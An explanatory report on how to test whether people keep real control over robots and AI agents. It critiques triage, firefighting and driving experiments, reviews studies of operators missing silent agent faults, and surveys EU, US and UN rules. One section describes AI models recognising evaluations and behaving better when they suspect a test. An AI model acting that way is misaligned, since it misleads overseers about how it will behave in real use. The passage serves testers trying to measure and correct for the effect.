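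Each decision changed how many beds were left, so filling intensive care early could lead to several violations later. This means each person's 64 decisions can't be counted as 64 independent trials. The researchers avoided overstating their evidence by giving each person one compliance score per condition and comparing those scores. The experiment is reasonable evidence that some kinds of help go with better compliance among laypeople, but weak evidence about who was in control.

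### Supervising two firefighting robots

The firefighting experiment by Verhagen and colleagues had more people and fewer runs. Each of the 72 participants supervised two robots for one run each. The less autonomous robot (threshold 3.5) handed over 71% of all decisions, while the more autonomous one (threshold 5.0) handed over 19%.

The researchers also divided the participants into three groups, which received different messages when a robot allocated a decision. All the messages described the situation, the options and the sensitivity score. One group saw only this information, the second also saw how much each feature, such as the temperature, had contributed to the score, and the third also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

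The table gives the size of each effect. The published figures match a measure called Cohen's f. By convention, an f of 0.1 is small, 0.25 is medium and 0.4 is large.

| Measure | Effect of the robot's autonomy | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's competence | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Trust in the robot's morals | 0.36 | 0.19 (not significant) |
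| Stated agreement with who decided | 0.33 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Share of allocations left unchanged | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Overall control score | 0.26 | 0.21 (not significant) |

All the significant effects of autonomy favoured the less autonomous robot. Participants trusted its morals more, agreed with it more, overrode it less and had a higher control score with it.

Participants who saw the possible consequences took back more decisions than the others. With the more autonomous robot, they also took decisions back more often as the sensitivity score rose above about 4.1. In the other two groups, the rate stayed roughly flat, as one would expect if people pressed the button without regard to how sensitive the decision was. The rise with sensitivity is therefore more relevant to control than a simple increase in interventions would be. The result is tentative because each point on the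 curve is based on about 25 decisions on average, and some on as few as 12.

One of the tests supporting the effect of explanations treats every decision as independent. Its published figures imply about 1,900 decisions, or 26 per participant. If the correlation between decisions by the same person were only 0.08, the design effect would be about 3 and the result would no longer be significant. Another test, which used one score per person for each robot, also found an effect.

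#### How the control score worked

Verhagen and colleagues calculated the overall control score with the cascade method, which here meant taking the lowest of five measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

- felt control
- answers to questions about the situation
- answers to questions about the robot
- the rate of correct behaviour when intervening or leaving a decision alone
- two ratings of moral responsibility

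The average was 50.6% for the less autonomous robot and 46.9% for the more autonomous one, a gap of about a third of the standard deviation between participants.

Participants' answers to questions about the robot were the lowest-scoring measure in 39% of cases, more often than any other. Some questions tested whether participants knew when the robot would keep a decision, and others whether they knew which victim it had found in which office. Someone who forgot an office number could therefore get a low control score even if they had caught every decision the robot wrongly kept.

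The rate of correct behaviour combines missed and needless interventions in a single figure, and it favoured the less autonomous robot. That robot never kept a decision that the researchers thought a human should make, so a participant who never touched the controls would have scored 100% with it. With the other robot, the same participant would have missed every critical event. Part of the difference in the control score therefore reflects control the designers had already exercised rather than anything the operators did.

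#### Did the experiment follow the earlier advice?

After their focus group in 2024, Verhagen and colleagues recommended using hit rates, multiple simulations and follow-up interviews. Verhagen's doctoral dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), includes both papers and describes the firefighting experiment as an application of the method from the focus group, but the experiment followed the recommendations only in part.

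On average, participants took back 27% of the decisions that the more autonomous robot wrongly kept. The standard deviation between participants was 30 percentage points, larger than the average, so some people took back many of these decisions and others few or none. The 27% hit rate appears in the discussion of the results, but the control score used a different measure.

Each of the 72 participants had only one run with each robot. The results show fairly well how a robot performs with operators like these, but they are a poor guide to any one operator, who may have performed unusually well or badly in that quarter of an hour.

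The researchers interviewed 22 of the 72 participants. Those who had left decisions with the robot mostly said that they trusted it and found it competent, predictable and ethical. One participant who had taken decisions back said they had judged each situation separately because "I did not understand how the sensitivity was calculated".

Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed any difference between the two robots, although one handed over almost four times as large a share of decisions as the other, which is a poor sign for tracing. Of these 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement. The lower agreement with the more autonomous robot supports this, but the 22 who preferred the less autonomous robot are less than a third of all participants.

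### Steering away from a motorcyclist

George and colleagues tested 24 drivers aged 23 to 36, all students or researchers at Delft University of Technology. The drivers wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back against their hands. Each drive covered 1.4 kilometres of country road in about 103 seconds. The car kept a steady 50 km/h and overtook slower vehicles while facing oncoming traffic. Drivers had no pedals, so they could only steer.

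After four practice drives and one manual drive, each person did eight automated drives. During each automated drive, the car began to steer into a motorcyclist as if it had not detected them, and it gave no warning (a silent fault). However, the experimenters had told the drivers beforehand that the automation was still in development and could cause collisions, and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

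The experiment compared two ways of dividing the steering between the driver and the automation. In *haptic shared control*, both applied force to the wheel all the time. In *traded control*, the automation stopped applying force when the driver pushed hard enough, and began to take over again about a second after the driver stopped pushing. Each person drove four times with each method, in random order.

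#### Confirmed and failed hypotheses

George and colleagues had eight hypotheses about how driving would differ between the two modes, and the results confirmed four. With shared control, drivers reacted faster to the fault, needed less peak force, kept a longer time to collision and took over more often. The modes did not differ significantly in how much the driver and the car pushed against each other, how often drivers reversed their steering, how smooth the drive was or how far the car strayed from its planned path.

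Two of the four confirmed differences, in reaction times and in the number of takeovers, may come partly from how the researchers defined a reaction or takeover. With shared control, it began when the driver's force opposed the car's. With traded control, it began when the driver's force was large enough to disengage the automation.

Another 15 hypotheses linked behaviour to feelings. After each automated drive, drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". The results supported only one hypothesis, that the more the driver and the car pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Tests of thirteen others showed no significant relationship.

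The remaining result was significant but contradicted the researchers' prediction that drivers who reacted faster would feel more in control. Slower reactions were associated with feeling more in control (p = 0.014). After Holm's correction for the 15 tests, the one confirmed hypothesis (p = 0.001) would remain significant, but this result would not, because it would need a p-value below about 0.0036. The finding justifies another experiment but is too weak to rely on by itself.

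If the relationship is real, it could have several causes. Drivers who felt in control may have become complacent and reacted late. George and colleagues doubt this, because shared control produced both faster reactions and, in an exploratory analysis, higher ratings of control. But this doesn't rule out complacency, because their model adjusted for the mode, and the relationship within each mode can run in the opposite direction to the difference between modes.

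They suggest instead that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which makes the driver feel more in control. But the model also held the driver's maximum steering force constant, which weakens this explanation. A third possibility is that people who generally react slowly also tend to give high ratings. The model allowed each driver a different average rating, but it did not separate the effect of reacting more slowly than usual from the effect of being someone who generally reacts slowly.

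#### What the driving experiment can support

This experiment has the clearest critical events of the three. The car would have hit the motorcyclist if the driver had not intervened, so every avoided collision was the driver's doing. The researchers analysed how quickly drivers reacted and how close they came to a collision, but none of the nine measures of driving is a hit rate, because the researchers did not count how many faults drivers caught.

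The 24 drivers faced 192 faults in total, but only 24 of these were a driver's first, and even those came after a warning that the car might cause a collision. The results therefore describe how people correct a fault they expect. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method, not as general findings about drivers.

### The designs side by side

| | Triage | Firefighting | Driving |
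|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21 | 72 | 24 |
| Trials per person | 4 runs of 16 patients | 2 runs, one with each robot | 8 automated drives and 1 manual drive |
| Critical events | None marked in advance; every decision scored against guidelines | Sensitive decisions kept by the more autonomous robot; none with the other | 1 silent fault per automated drive, 192 in all |
| Comparison without the human | None; the autonomous agent still used each participant's values | None | None run, but the car would have hit the motorcyclist |
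| Treatment of repeated measures | One score per person and condition | One score per person and robot in the main tests; one further test treated decisions as independent | Mixed models with an adjustment for each driver |

The easiest improvement is in the row about the missing human. The firefighting researchers could have run both robots with nobody at the controls and compared the number of victims rescued. Those runs would have needed only computer time.

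All three experiments handled repeated measures fairly well, and their most serious weaknesses were in other areas. The triage experiment used separate patient series, and its compliance score did not measure control. A better statistical model could not have fixed either problem. The driving experiment had the best model of the three but used it to analyse reaction times and ratings, although hits and misses would have been the most direct evidence of control.

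### People who supervise AI agents

The machines in these experiments followed fixed rules or a recorded path. Researchers have since begun to study people who supervise AI agents that write software or use websites for them.

Comparisons with the machine alone are more common in this field. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, cites several systems in which a person and an agent together performed better than a fully autonomous agent. This is evidence that the person contributes something, which may be catching errors or supplying preferences that the agent could not have known.

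In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked directly at whether people catch errors. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several described checking an agent's work at first, then stopping once it had proved reliable. Some didn't notice they had stopped until something went visibly wrong. One said a reference to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

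In the experiment that followed, 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct, visibly faulty (it failed an automatic check) or silently faulty (it passed the check). Every participant encountered all three kinds. The researchers recorded what participants looked at and clicked on, and measured their heart activity.

Participants easily identified the faulty code when the check failed. They often missed the silent faults, and were often highly confident when they did. Many had done some checking, but they either misread evidence of the fault or ran general tests that could not have revealed it.

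Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish between feeling vigilant, acting vigilantly and catching what matters. A log that counts only how often an operator opens messages or runs tests would record vigilant behavior, which a reader could easily mistake for catching what matters. The difference between silent and visible faults also matters for anyone who inserts faults on purpose. If every inserted fault sets off an alarm, the trials measure how people respond to alarms, and the hit rate will probably overstate how often people catch silent faults.

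*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined dark patterns, which are website designs, such as hidden terms or preselected options, that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these tricks when they supervised a web agent. But they also felt less in control, noticed fewer of the tricks and found the work more mentally demanding. They had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and 13 of them said they had to guess why it made its choices.

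### Why felt and recorded control come apart

In several experiments, felt control did not match recorded behaviour. In the triage experiment, compliance changed with the team design, but felt control did not detectably change. Slower drivers felt more in control, and programmers were confident about code whose faults they had missed. People who supervised a web agent avoided more tricks but felt less in control.

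The firefighting experiment contains a weaker hint of the same kind. Felt control was the lowest of the five measures in 26% of cases with the less autonomous robot and in 12% with the more autonomous one, although the less autonomous robot had the higher overall score. Verhagen and colleagues think making more decisions put participants under more pressure. The comparison is inconclusive because other measures were often even lower than felt control with the more autonomous robot.

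#### Poor questionnaires

One explanation is that the questionnaires do not measure control very well. In the triage experiment, participants decided about every patient when they worked alone and about none when the agent was autonomous. A good questionnaire should register such a large change, but the ratings did not differ significantly. The small sample may partly explain this, and some participants may have felt that the agent was carrying out their wishes. Still, if ratings hardly change when people stop making decisions altogether, they are unlikely to detect the smaller differences in control between two screens or two robots.

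The driving experiment's question has other weaknesses. It covered the whole drive, while the reaction time came from a single moment. It was also about whether control was "sufficient", so a driver who swerved late and missed the motorcyclist could truthfully say yes, because they had enough control to avoid the crash.

Ratings can also reflect something other than what the statement describes. Drivers' ratings of how well the car understood them varied with how hard it pushed against their hands, even though it followed a fixed path and could not understand them. Drivers also felt highly responsible in both modes. George and colleagues suggest that telling people they are responsible is enough to make them feel responsible, even when the system limits what they can do.

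#### Mistaken operators

The other explanation is that the questionnaires accurately record what operators believe, but the operators are wrong about their own control. The coding experiment gives this the strongest support, because code either contains a fault or doesn't, so participants who were confident in faulty code were mistaken. Some of these errors are unavoidable, since even someone with well-calibrated confidence will be wrong about one time in ten when they are 90% sure. But participants made them often, and mostly when no alarm warned them.

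Operators may be especially likely to overestimate their control because they rarely find out what they missed. A firefighter who doesn't notice that the robot wrongly kept a decision for itself will usually see it carry on and rescue the victim, with no sign that anything was missed. Similarly, a driver who narrowly avoids a collision may remember the escape better than the delay that came before it.

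Operators who wrongly believe they are in control are more dangerous than a poor questionnaire. People who know they are overloaded can ask for fewer messages or a second operator, but these operators will not, and they may tell the manufacturer that the design is fine.

#### When the recorded measure is wrong

Recorded behaviour can mislead, as can participants' feelings of control. People who supervised a web agent fell for fewer tricks but also noticed fewer of them, so at least some of the improvement probably came from the agent. Their feeling of having less control may have been accurate, in which case it would be a mistake to treat the better results as evidence of human control. The same may be true of triage, where compliance partly measured how much help participants had.

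#### Telling the explanations apart

Testers can distinguish a poor questionnaire from a mistaken operator by asking questions they can check against the log. After a run, they might ask how many decisions the robot wrongly kept, how many of those the operator took back, and how long the operator had to act on a particular decision. Suppose an operator faced ten critical events and caught five. If the operator reports catching nearly all, they are mistaken about their own performance. If they correctly report five and still give their control the highest rating, they probably mean something different by "control" than the testers do, and the testers should reword the question.

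Testers can also include a few runs in which the operator has little or no control, for example because the robot makes every decision and the operator's button for taking over is switched off. The operators should know this so that their ratings can reflect it. If the ratings barely fall, the questionnaire is not sensitive enough to detect smaller differences in control.

The two problems also need different remedies. Better questions would fix a poor questionnaire, but mistaken operators need to see what they missed. A trainer could replay the critical events after each session, including those that turned out well, and show the operator where the robot kept a decision it should have left to a person. Faults in later trials would then no longer surprise the operator, so the replay should come after the last measured fault.

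## Do results from simulated trials hold in real use?

Suppose operators catch 80% of inserted faults in a simulator but would catch only 70% of the same faults at a real fire. More simulated trials would bring the estimate closer to 80%, which is the wrong number. Statisticians call this gap of ten points bias, and it adds to the random error that comes from having a limited number of trials:

typical error = √(bias² + p(1 − p) / n)

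where p is the hit rate in the simulator and n is the number of independent critical events. With 50 faults, the typical error is 11.5 points. With 5,000 it is still 10.0 points. The larger test may even do more damage, because people will trust it more. After 40 hits out of 50, the 95% interval runs from 66% to 90% and includes the true rate at real fires. After 4,000 hits out of 5,000, it runs from 79% to 81%, and the fire brigade would confidently rule out the correct answer.

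Nobody can tell the size or even the direction of the bias from the simulated results alone. Testers have to identify how the simulation differs from real use and consider how each difference might affect operators and machines.

### No real harm

Operators may take less care in a simulator than they would at a fire, because nobody dies when they miss a decision. But they also know that researchers are watching, which may make them more careful, and they don't have to cope with real fear.

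The 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues shows how far a simulation can recreate the pressure. In it, seven health care professionals in the Netherlands did an earlier version of the triage task that Van den Bosch and colleagues later gave to laypeople. They were ambulance nurses according to the paper's introduction, but according to its methods section, four had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in a hospital. Each spent about two hours with an interviewer. They sorted 16 patients alone, then 16 more with each of three agents: one that gave advice, one that shared the patients with them and one that decided everything itself. They thought aloud as they worked and answered questions after each round with an agent.

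The professionals rated the realism of the scenario and its pressures at about 76 out of 100, although two thought the patients arrived too fast. When working with the advice agent, all seven said they felt responsible for the patients' well-being, and most said they felt stressed. Van der Waa and colleagues took the realism ratings as reassurance that the task was suitable for studying control. The ratings show that people who knew the work found the task believable, but not that they would make the same decisions in a hospital. The most relevant questionnaire item was whether participants had made decisions they "would not want to make in real life". But someone who agreed might have meant that they would decide differently in real life, or only that they hoped never to face such a choice.

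### Consequences that come late

The professionals felt in control when the agent only advised them. When they shared the patients with it, most found it hard to keep an overview, but all valued being able to overrule its choice of who should handle which patient. They felt no control over the autonomous agent. It followed values they had stated in a questionnaire beforehand, but none of them experienced filling it in as a way of controlling the agent. They also felt least responsible for the patients this agent handled.

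Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel less control and less responsibility when the consequences of their choices come late. If so, prior control has a serious weakness, because the people who write a machine's instructions may not feel responsible for what it does months later.

However, the study can't show that the delay was the cause. The autonomous agent also took away the option to overrule, and it decided faster than people could follow. Participants always worked with it last, when they may have been tired. The missing override may well have mattered more than the delay, since all the participants stressed how uncomfortable they were without it. The only participant who favoured the autonomous agent did so on condition that people could overrule it. A better test would keep the override and change only how soon the results appear.

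The simulation also sped up patients' recovery and decline, so participants saw within minutes outcomes that might take days to appear in a hospital. If delayed consequences weaken people's sense of control, a simulator that shows them sooner will make doctors feel more in control than they would at work.

### Stand-in participants

Many experiments use students or other laypeople because professionals are scarce and expensive. But professionals know things about the work that a simulation's designers may have overlooked. Eight soldiers showed this in an exercise by van Diggelen and colleagues. They wore virtual reality headsets and walked on a treadmill through a town where an explosion had damaged a block of flats, working with dog-shaped robots. A week later, they returned for a workshop on what mattered to them in such a mission.

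The soldiers felt less in control when they didn't know what an unseen robot was doing, and they found it hard to be sure that a robot within view was not hostile. But several said that having control should not mean more work, such as having to approve many of the robot's actions. These wishes conflict, because a robot that reports everything it does keeps its operator informed but also gives the operator more to do. Van Diggelen and colleagues added requirements on both points to the next design, and suggested more prior control to limit the messages. This suggestion calls for caution, because the health professionals got no feeling of control from instructing the agent beforehand.

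The soldiers also noticed practical problems that students would have been less likely to think of. A robot whose camera is 70 centimetres above the ground may miss a victim whom a standing person would see. An enemy who spots the robot knows that soldiers are probably close behind.

Feedback from eight people can improve a design, but it doesn't show how often soldiers would catch a robot's errors, which the exercise wasn't designed to measure. To find out how much the choice of participants matters, testers could put students and firefighters through the same simulated fires and compare their hit rates. If the rates were close, students could do more of the later testing.

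### Short sessions and simplified machines

A two-hour session captures the start of a working relationship that may last for years. Van Diggelen and colleagues expect control to improve with experience, as people learn to predict what a system will do. But several of the AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed stopped checking an agent once it had proved reliable, which reduced their control. After a year, a firefighter may both understand the robot much better and watch it much less.

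The soldiers expected trust in robots to grow slowly and to vanish quickly after a failure. If they are right, an operator's behaviour in service will depend on how the robot has performed over the past weeks, a history that a short trial does not provide. Testers can bring some of the same operators back after several weeks of ordinary use, although a fault in the later trial will not be the first they have seen.

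The machines in simulations are usually simpler than real ones. The advice agent in the 2021 study recommended whatever treatment most of ten non-experts had chosen for each patient, as long as a bed was free. The professionals thought its advice reflected what doctors in general would decide. Many changed their minds when it disagreed with them, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". This is a sign that people can trust an agent too much. But in real use, doctors might have a much better agent, or might discover after a month of working with this one how little it knew.

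The robot in the soldiers' exercise was imaginary, and the researchers gave it the abilities they expected such robots to have in about eight years. This is a sensible way to find problems before anyone builds the robot, but the results may not apply to the finished version. Inserted faults have a related weakness, because an experimenter has to think of them first. A real robot may mistake steam for smoke or lose its position on a wet floor, and its operator may not know what such an error looks like on the screen.

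### The organisation around the operator

Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the decisions behind a military attack into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack itself. A trial with one operator at a console covers only the last few of these stages, so it leaves out the commander who sets the deadline and the planner who decides how many robots each person must watch.

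The people an operator works with can change the operator's hit rate even if the robot stays the same. An operator who freely took back decisions from the robot in the simulator may hesitate at work if an officer once reprimanded a colleague for delaying a rescue. Staff shortages could have the same effect, by leaving one person to do the work of two.

Testers can bring part of the organisation into the trials by using the brigade's real shift lengths, letting its managers write the robot's instructions and having its duty officers give the orders. They can also stage an accident and ask the brigade to investigate it as if it were real. If the investigators cannot find anyone who understood the robot and knew they were responsible for it, tracing has failed, even if the operators performed well.

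### AI models that recognise a test

A machine may also behave differently when someone is testing it. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. An AI model can do something similar without anyone programming it to, because it can detect clues such as an invented company name or an unusually convenient chance to cheat. Some models write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test.

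If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, then

measured rate = r × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it does not)

where r is the share of trials that it recognises. Take an agent that stops on command in 99% of the trials it recognises and in 80% of the others. If it recognises 70% of trials, the testers will measure 93%. In real use, where it seldom suspects a test, it will stop only about 80% of the time. The opposite mistake is dangerous as well. An agent that takes a real task for a test may run a risk it would otherwise avoid, because it assumes that nothing real is at stake.

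Testers can run the same tasks with and without a detail that suggests a test, adding it to randomly chosen trials. This is better than comparing trials in which the model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't, because a model may recognise a test without writing so, and the tasks that make it suspicious may differ in other ways. If the agent stops on command in 97 of 100 trials with the detail and 85 of 100 without it, the detail raises obedience by 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 20. Finding no difference rules out an effect only for that detail, since the model may be relying on other clues that appear in both sets of trials. Trials built from records of real tasks contain fewer such clues.

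If a model behaves better when it detects a test, some measures of control will be affected more than others. Its responsiveness to instructions will look too high. The hit rate for inserted faults is more reliable, because the experimenter causes those errors whether or not the model detects the test. But if the model makes fewer errors of its own during the trials, the testers will underestimate how many errors its operators will have to catch in real use.

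### Updates

Trial results describe the version of the system that the testers used. A developer may replace that version a week later, and a company that uses an AI model over the internet may not notice when the provider changes it.

Even an update that improves the machine can weaken the team of human and machine. In this invented example, the new robot makes half as many errors as the old one, but its errors are harder to spot:

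| | Robot's error rate | Operators' hit rate | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1.0% | 80% | 0.2% of decisions |
| New version | 0.5% | 40% | 0.3% of decisions |

A developer who tested only the robot would report a clear improvement. The brigade would have half as many errors overall but 50% more uncaught errors.

Repeating every trial after every update would be too expensive, and is probably unnecessary when only the colour of a map has changed. After each update, the brigade can at least rerun the trials that need no operators, such as those with reversed instructions. If the robot now decides differently in some scenarios, or makes different kinds of errors, the brigade should test operators again on those scenarios or errors. It should also ask its supplier to announce changes in advance.

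### Checking the simulator

The best check is to use the simulator to predict the result of a more realistic trial, write the prediction down, and then run the trial. In the fire brigade's invented trials, operators caught 26 of 48 first faults. The brigade might test 24 other firefighters in a training building with a real robot and real smoke, inserting one fault for each. At the simulated rate, about 13 of them would catch the fault. Allowing for chance in both sets of trials, any result from 8 to 18 would be consistent with that prediction.

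A small field trial can reveal a large bias in the simulator but not a modest one. Six hits would be good evidence that the simulator overstates how well operators perform. Thirteen hits would be less conclusive than they seem, because even if operators caught only 40% of such faults in the building, the number of hits would fall between 8 and 18 about four times in five.

Organisations can also compare how often people intervene in the simulator and in service. The expected rate is

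intervention rate = e × hit rate + (1 − e) × false alarm rate

where e is the machine's error rate. If operators have a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and the robot errs in 2.5% of decisions in the simulator, they will intervene in 6.9% of decisions. If it errs in only 0.1% of decisions in service, the same operators will intervene in 5.1%. A fall from 6.9% to 5.1% is therefore no sign that they have become careless.

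If operators intervened in only 2% of decisions, rather than the predicted 5.1%, something would have changed. They might have learned to leave routine decisions alone, or they might have stopped checking. But a rate of 5.1% wouldn't show that they still catch errors. Errors are so rare that almost all interventions are needless, so the rate would still be 5.0% if the operators caught no errors at all.

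The same caution applies to counts of how often people interrupt AI agents. Someone may interrupt a coding agent because it made a mistake, because they forgot to mention something or because they changed their mind. Few interruptions may mean a good agent or an inattentive user. The records become much more useful if they include the reason for each interruption and someone checks a sample of the uninterrupted work. Organisations can measure the hit rate in real use by inserting faults there too, as long as they block each one before it does damage, as Hsu and colleagues propose for banks.

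#### Field trials in stages

Van Diggelen and colleagues want designers to find failures before a system leaves the laboratory, because they consider the moral risks of learning from real-world failures too great. Field trials can limit those risks by introducing real conditions in stages. The robot might first follow real fires through the crew's cameras and make decisions that nobody carries out, while an operator away from the scene decides which to take back. Trials in the training building then add a physical robot, real smoke and unreliable radio contact. After that, the robot could work at a few real fires with a second supervisor who can stop it immediately.

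Changing one thing at a time also helps explain a disappointing result. If the hit rate drops when the same kind of firefighters move from the simulator to the training building, the choice of participants cannot be the reason for the drop. The brigade should decide in advance which results would mean returning the robot to an earlier stage.

Recording has to continue after release in the same form as in the trials, not only when there is an accident. The brigade needs the total number of decisions, the robot's version, each intervention and how much time the operator had to act. It can then add new kinds of errors to its scenarios and correct the error rate it assumed.

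### What the rules require

None of the main rules and negotiations on human control has produced a required number of trials or a pass mark.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The oversight measures must match the system's risks and level of autonomy. The article's only numerical requirement is that at least two people separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for policing and border control.

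Article 14 mostly sets out what people must be able to do. A developer could point to a stop button and clear instructions, but only trials would show whether people press the button in time. People's responses to inserted faults and their answers to questions about the system would be suitable evidence, though the article prescribes neither method.

These duties do not apply yet. *Article 113* of the EU's AI Act, as amended, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in one annex, which include hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes. Those standards are meant to help developers comply, so they would be a natural place to explain how to test human oversight.

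American weapons policy is more explicit about testing than Article 14 and comes closer to requiring trials with people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though it does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". Testing must be realistic, include opponents who adapt, and provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as intended. Before the armed forces may field certain autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify that the weapon's capabilities, controls and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment.

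The directive doesn't specify how much evidence is needed. It calls for a standard that fits the possible consequences of an unintended attack, and assigns an under secretary to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Such thresholds would apply to how well the weapon's autonomy performs, so a weapon could meet them even if its operator never notices its errors. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles are exempt from the review but still need testing.

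The directive sets stronger requirements for the period after the first operational tests. The armed forces must then collect data, check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features, and watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that require new tests.

The text may change. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has backed a draft law that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment".

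The UN talks are much further from a testing requirement. Midway through the November 2026 conference in Geneva, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the conference works by consensus, and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it would be binding.
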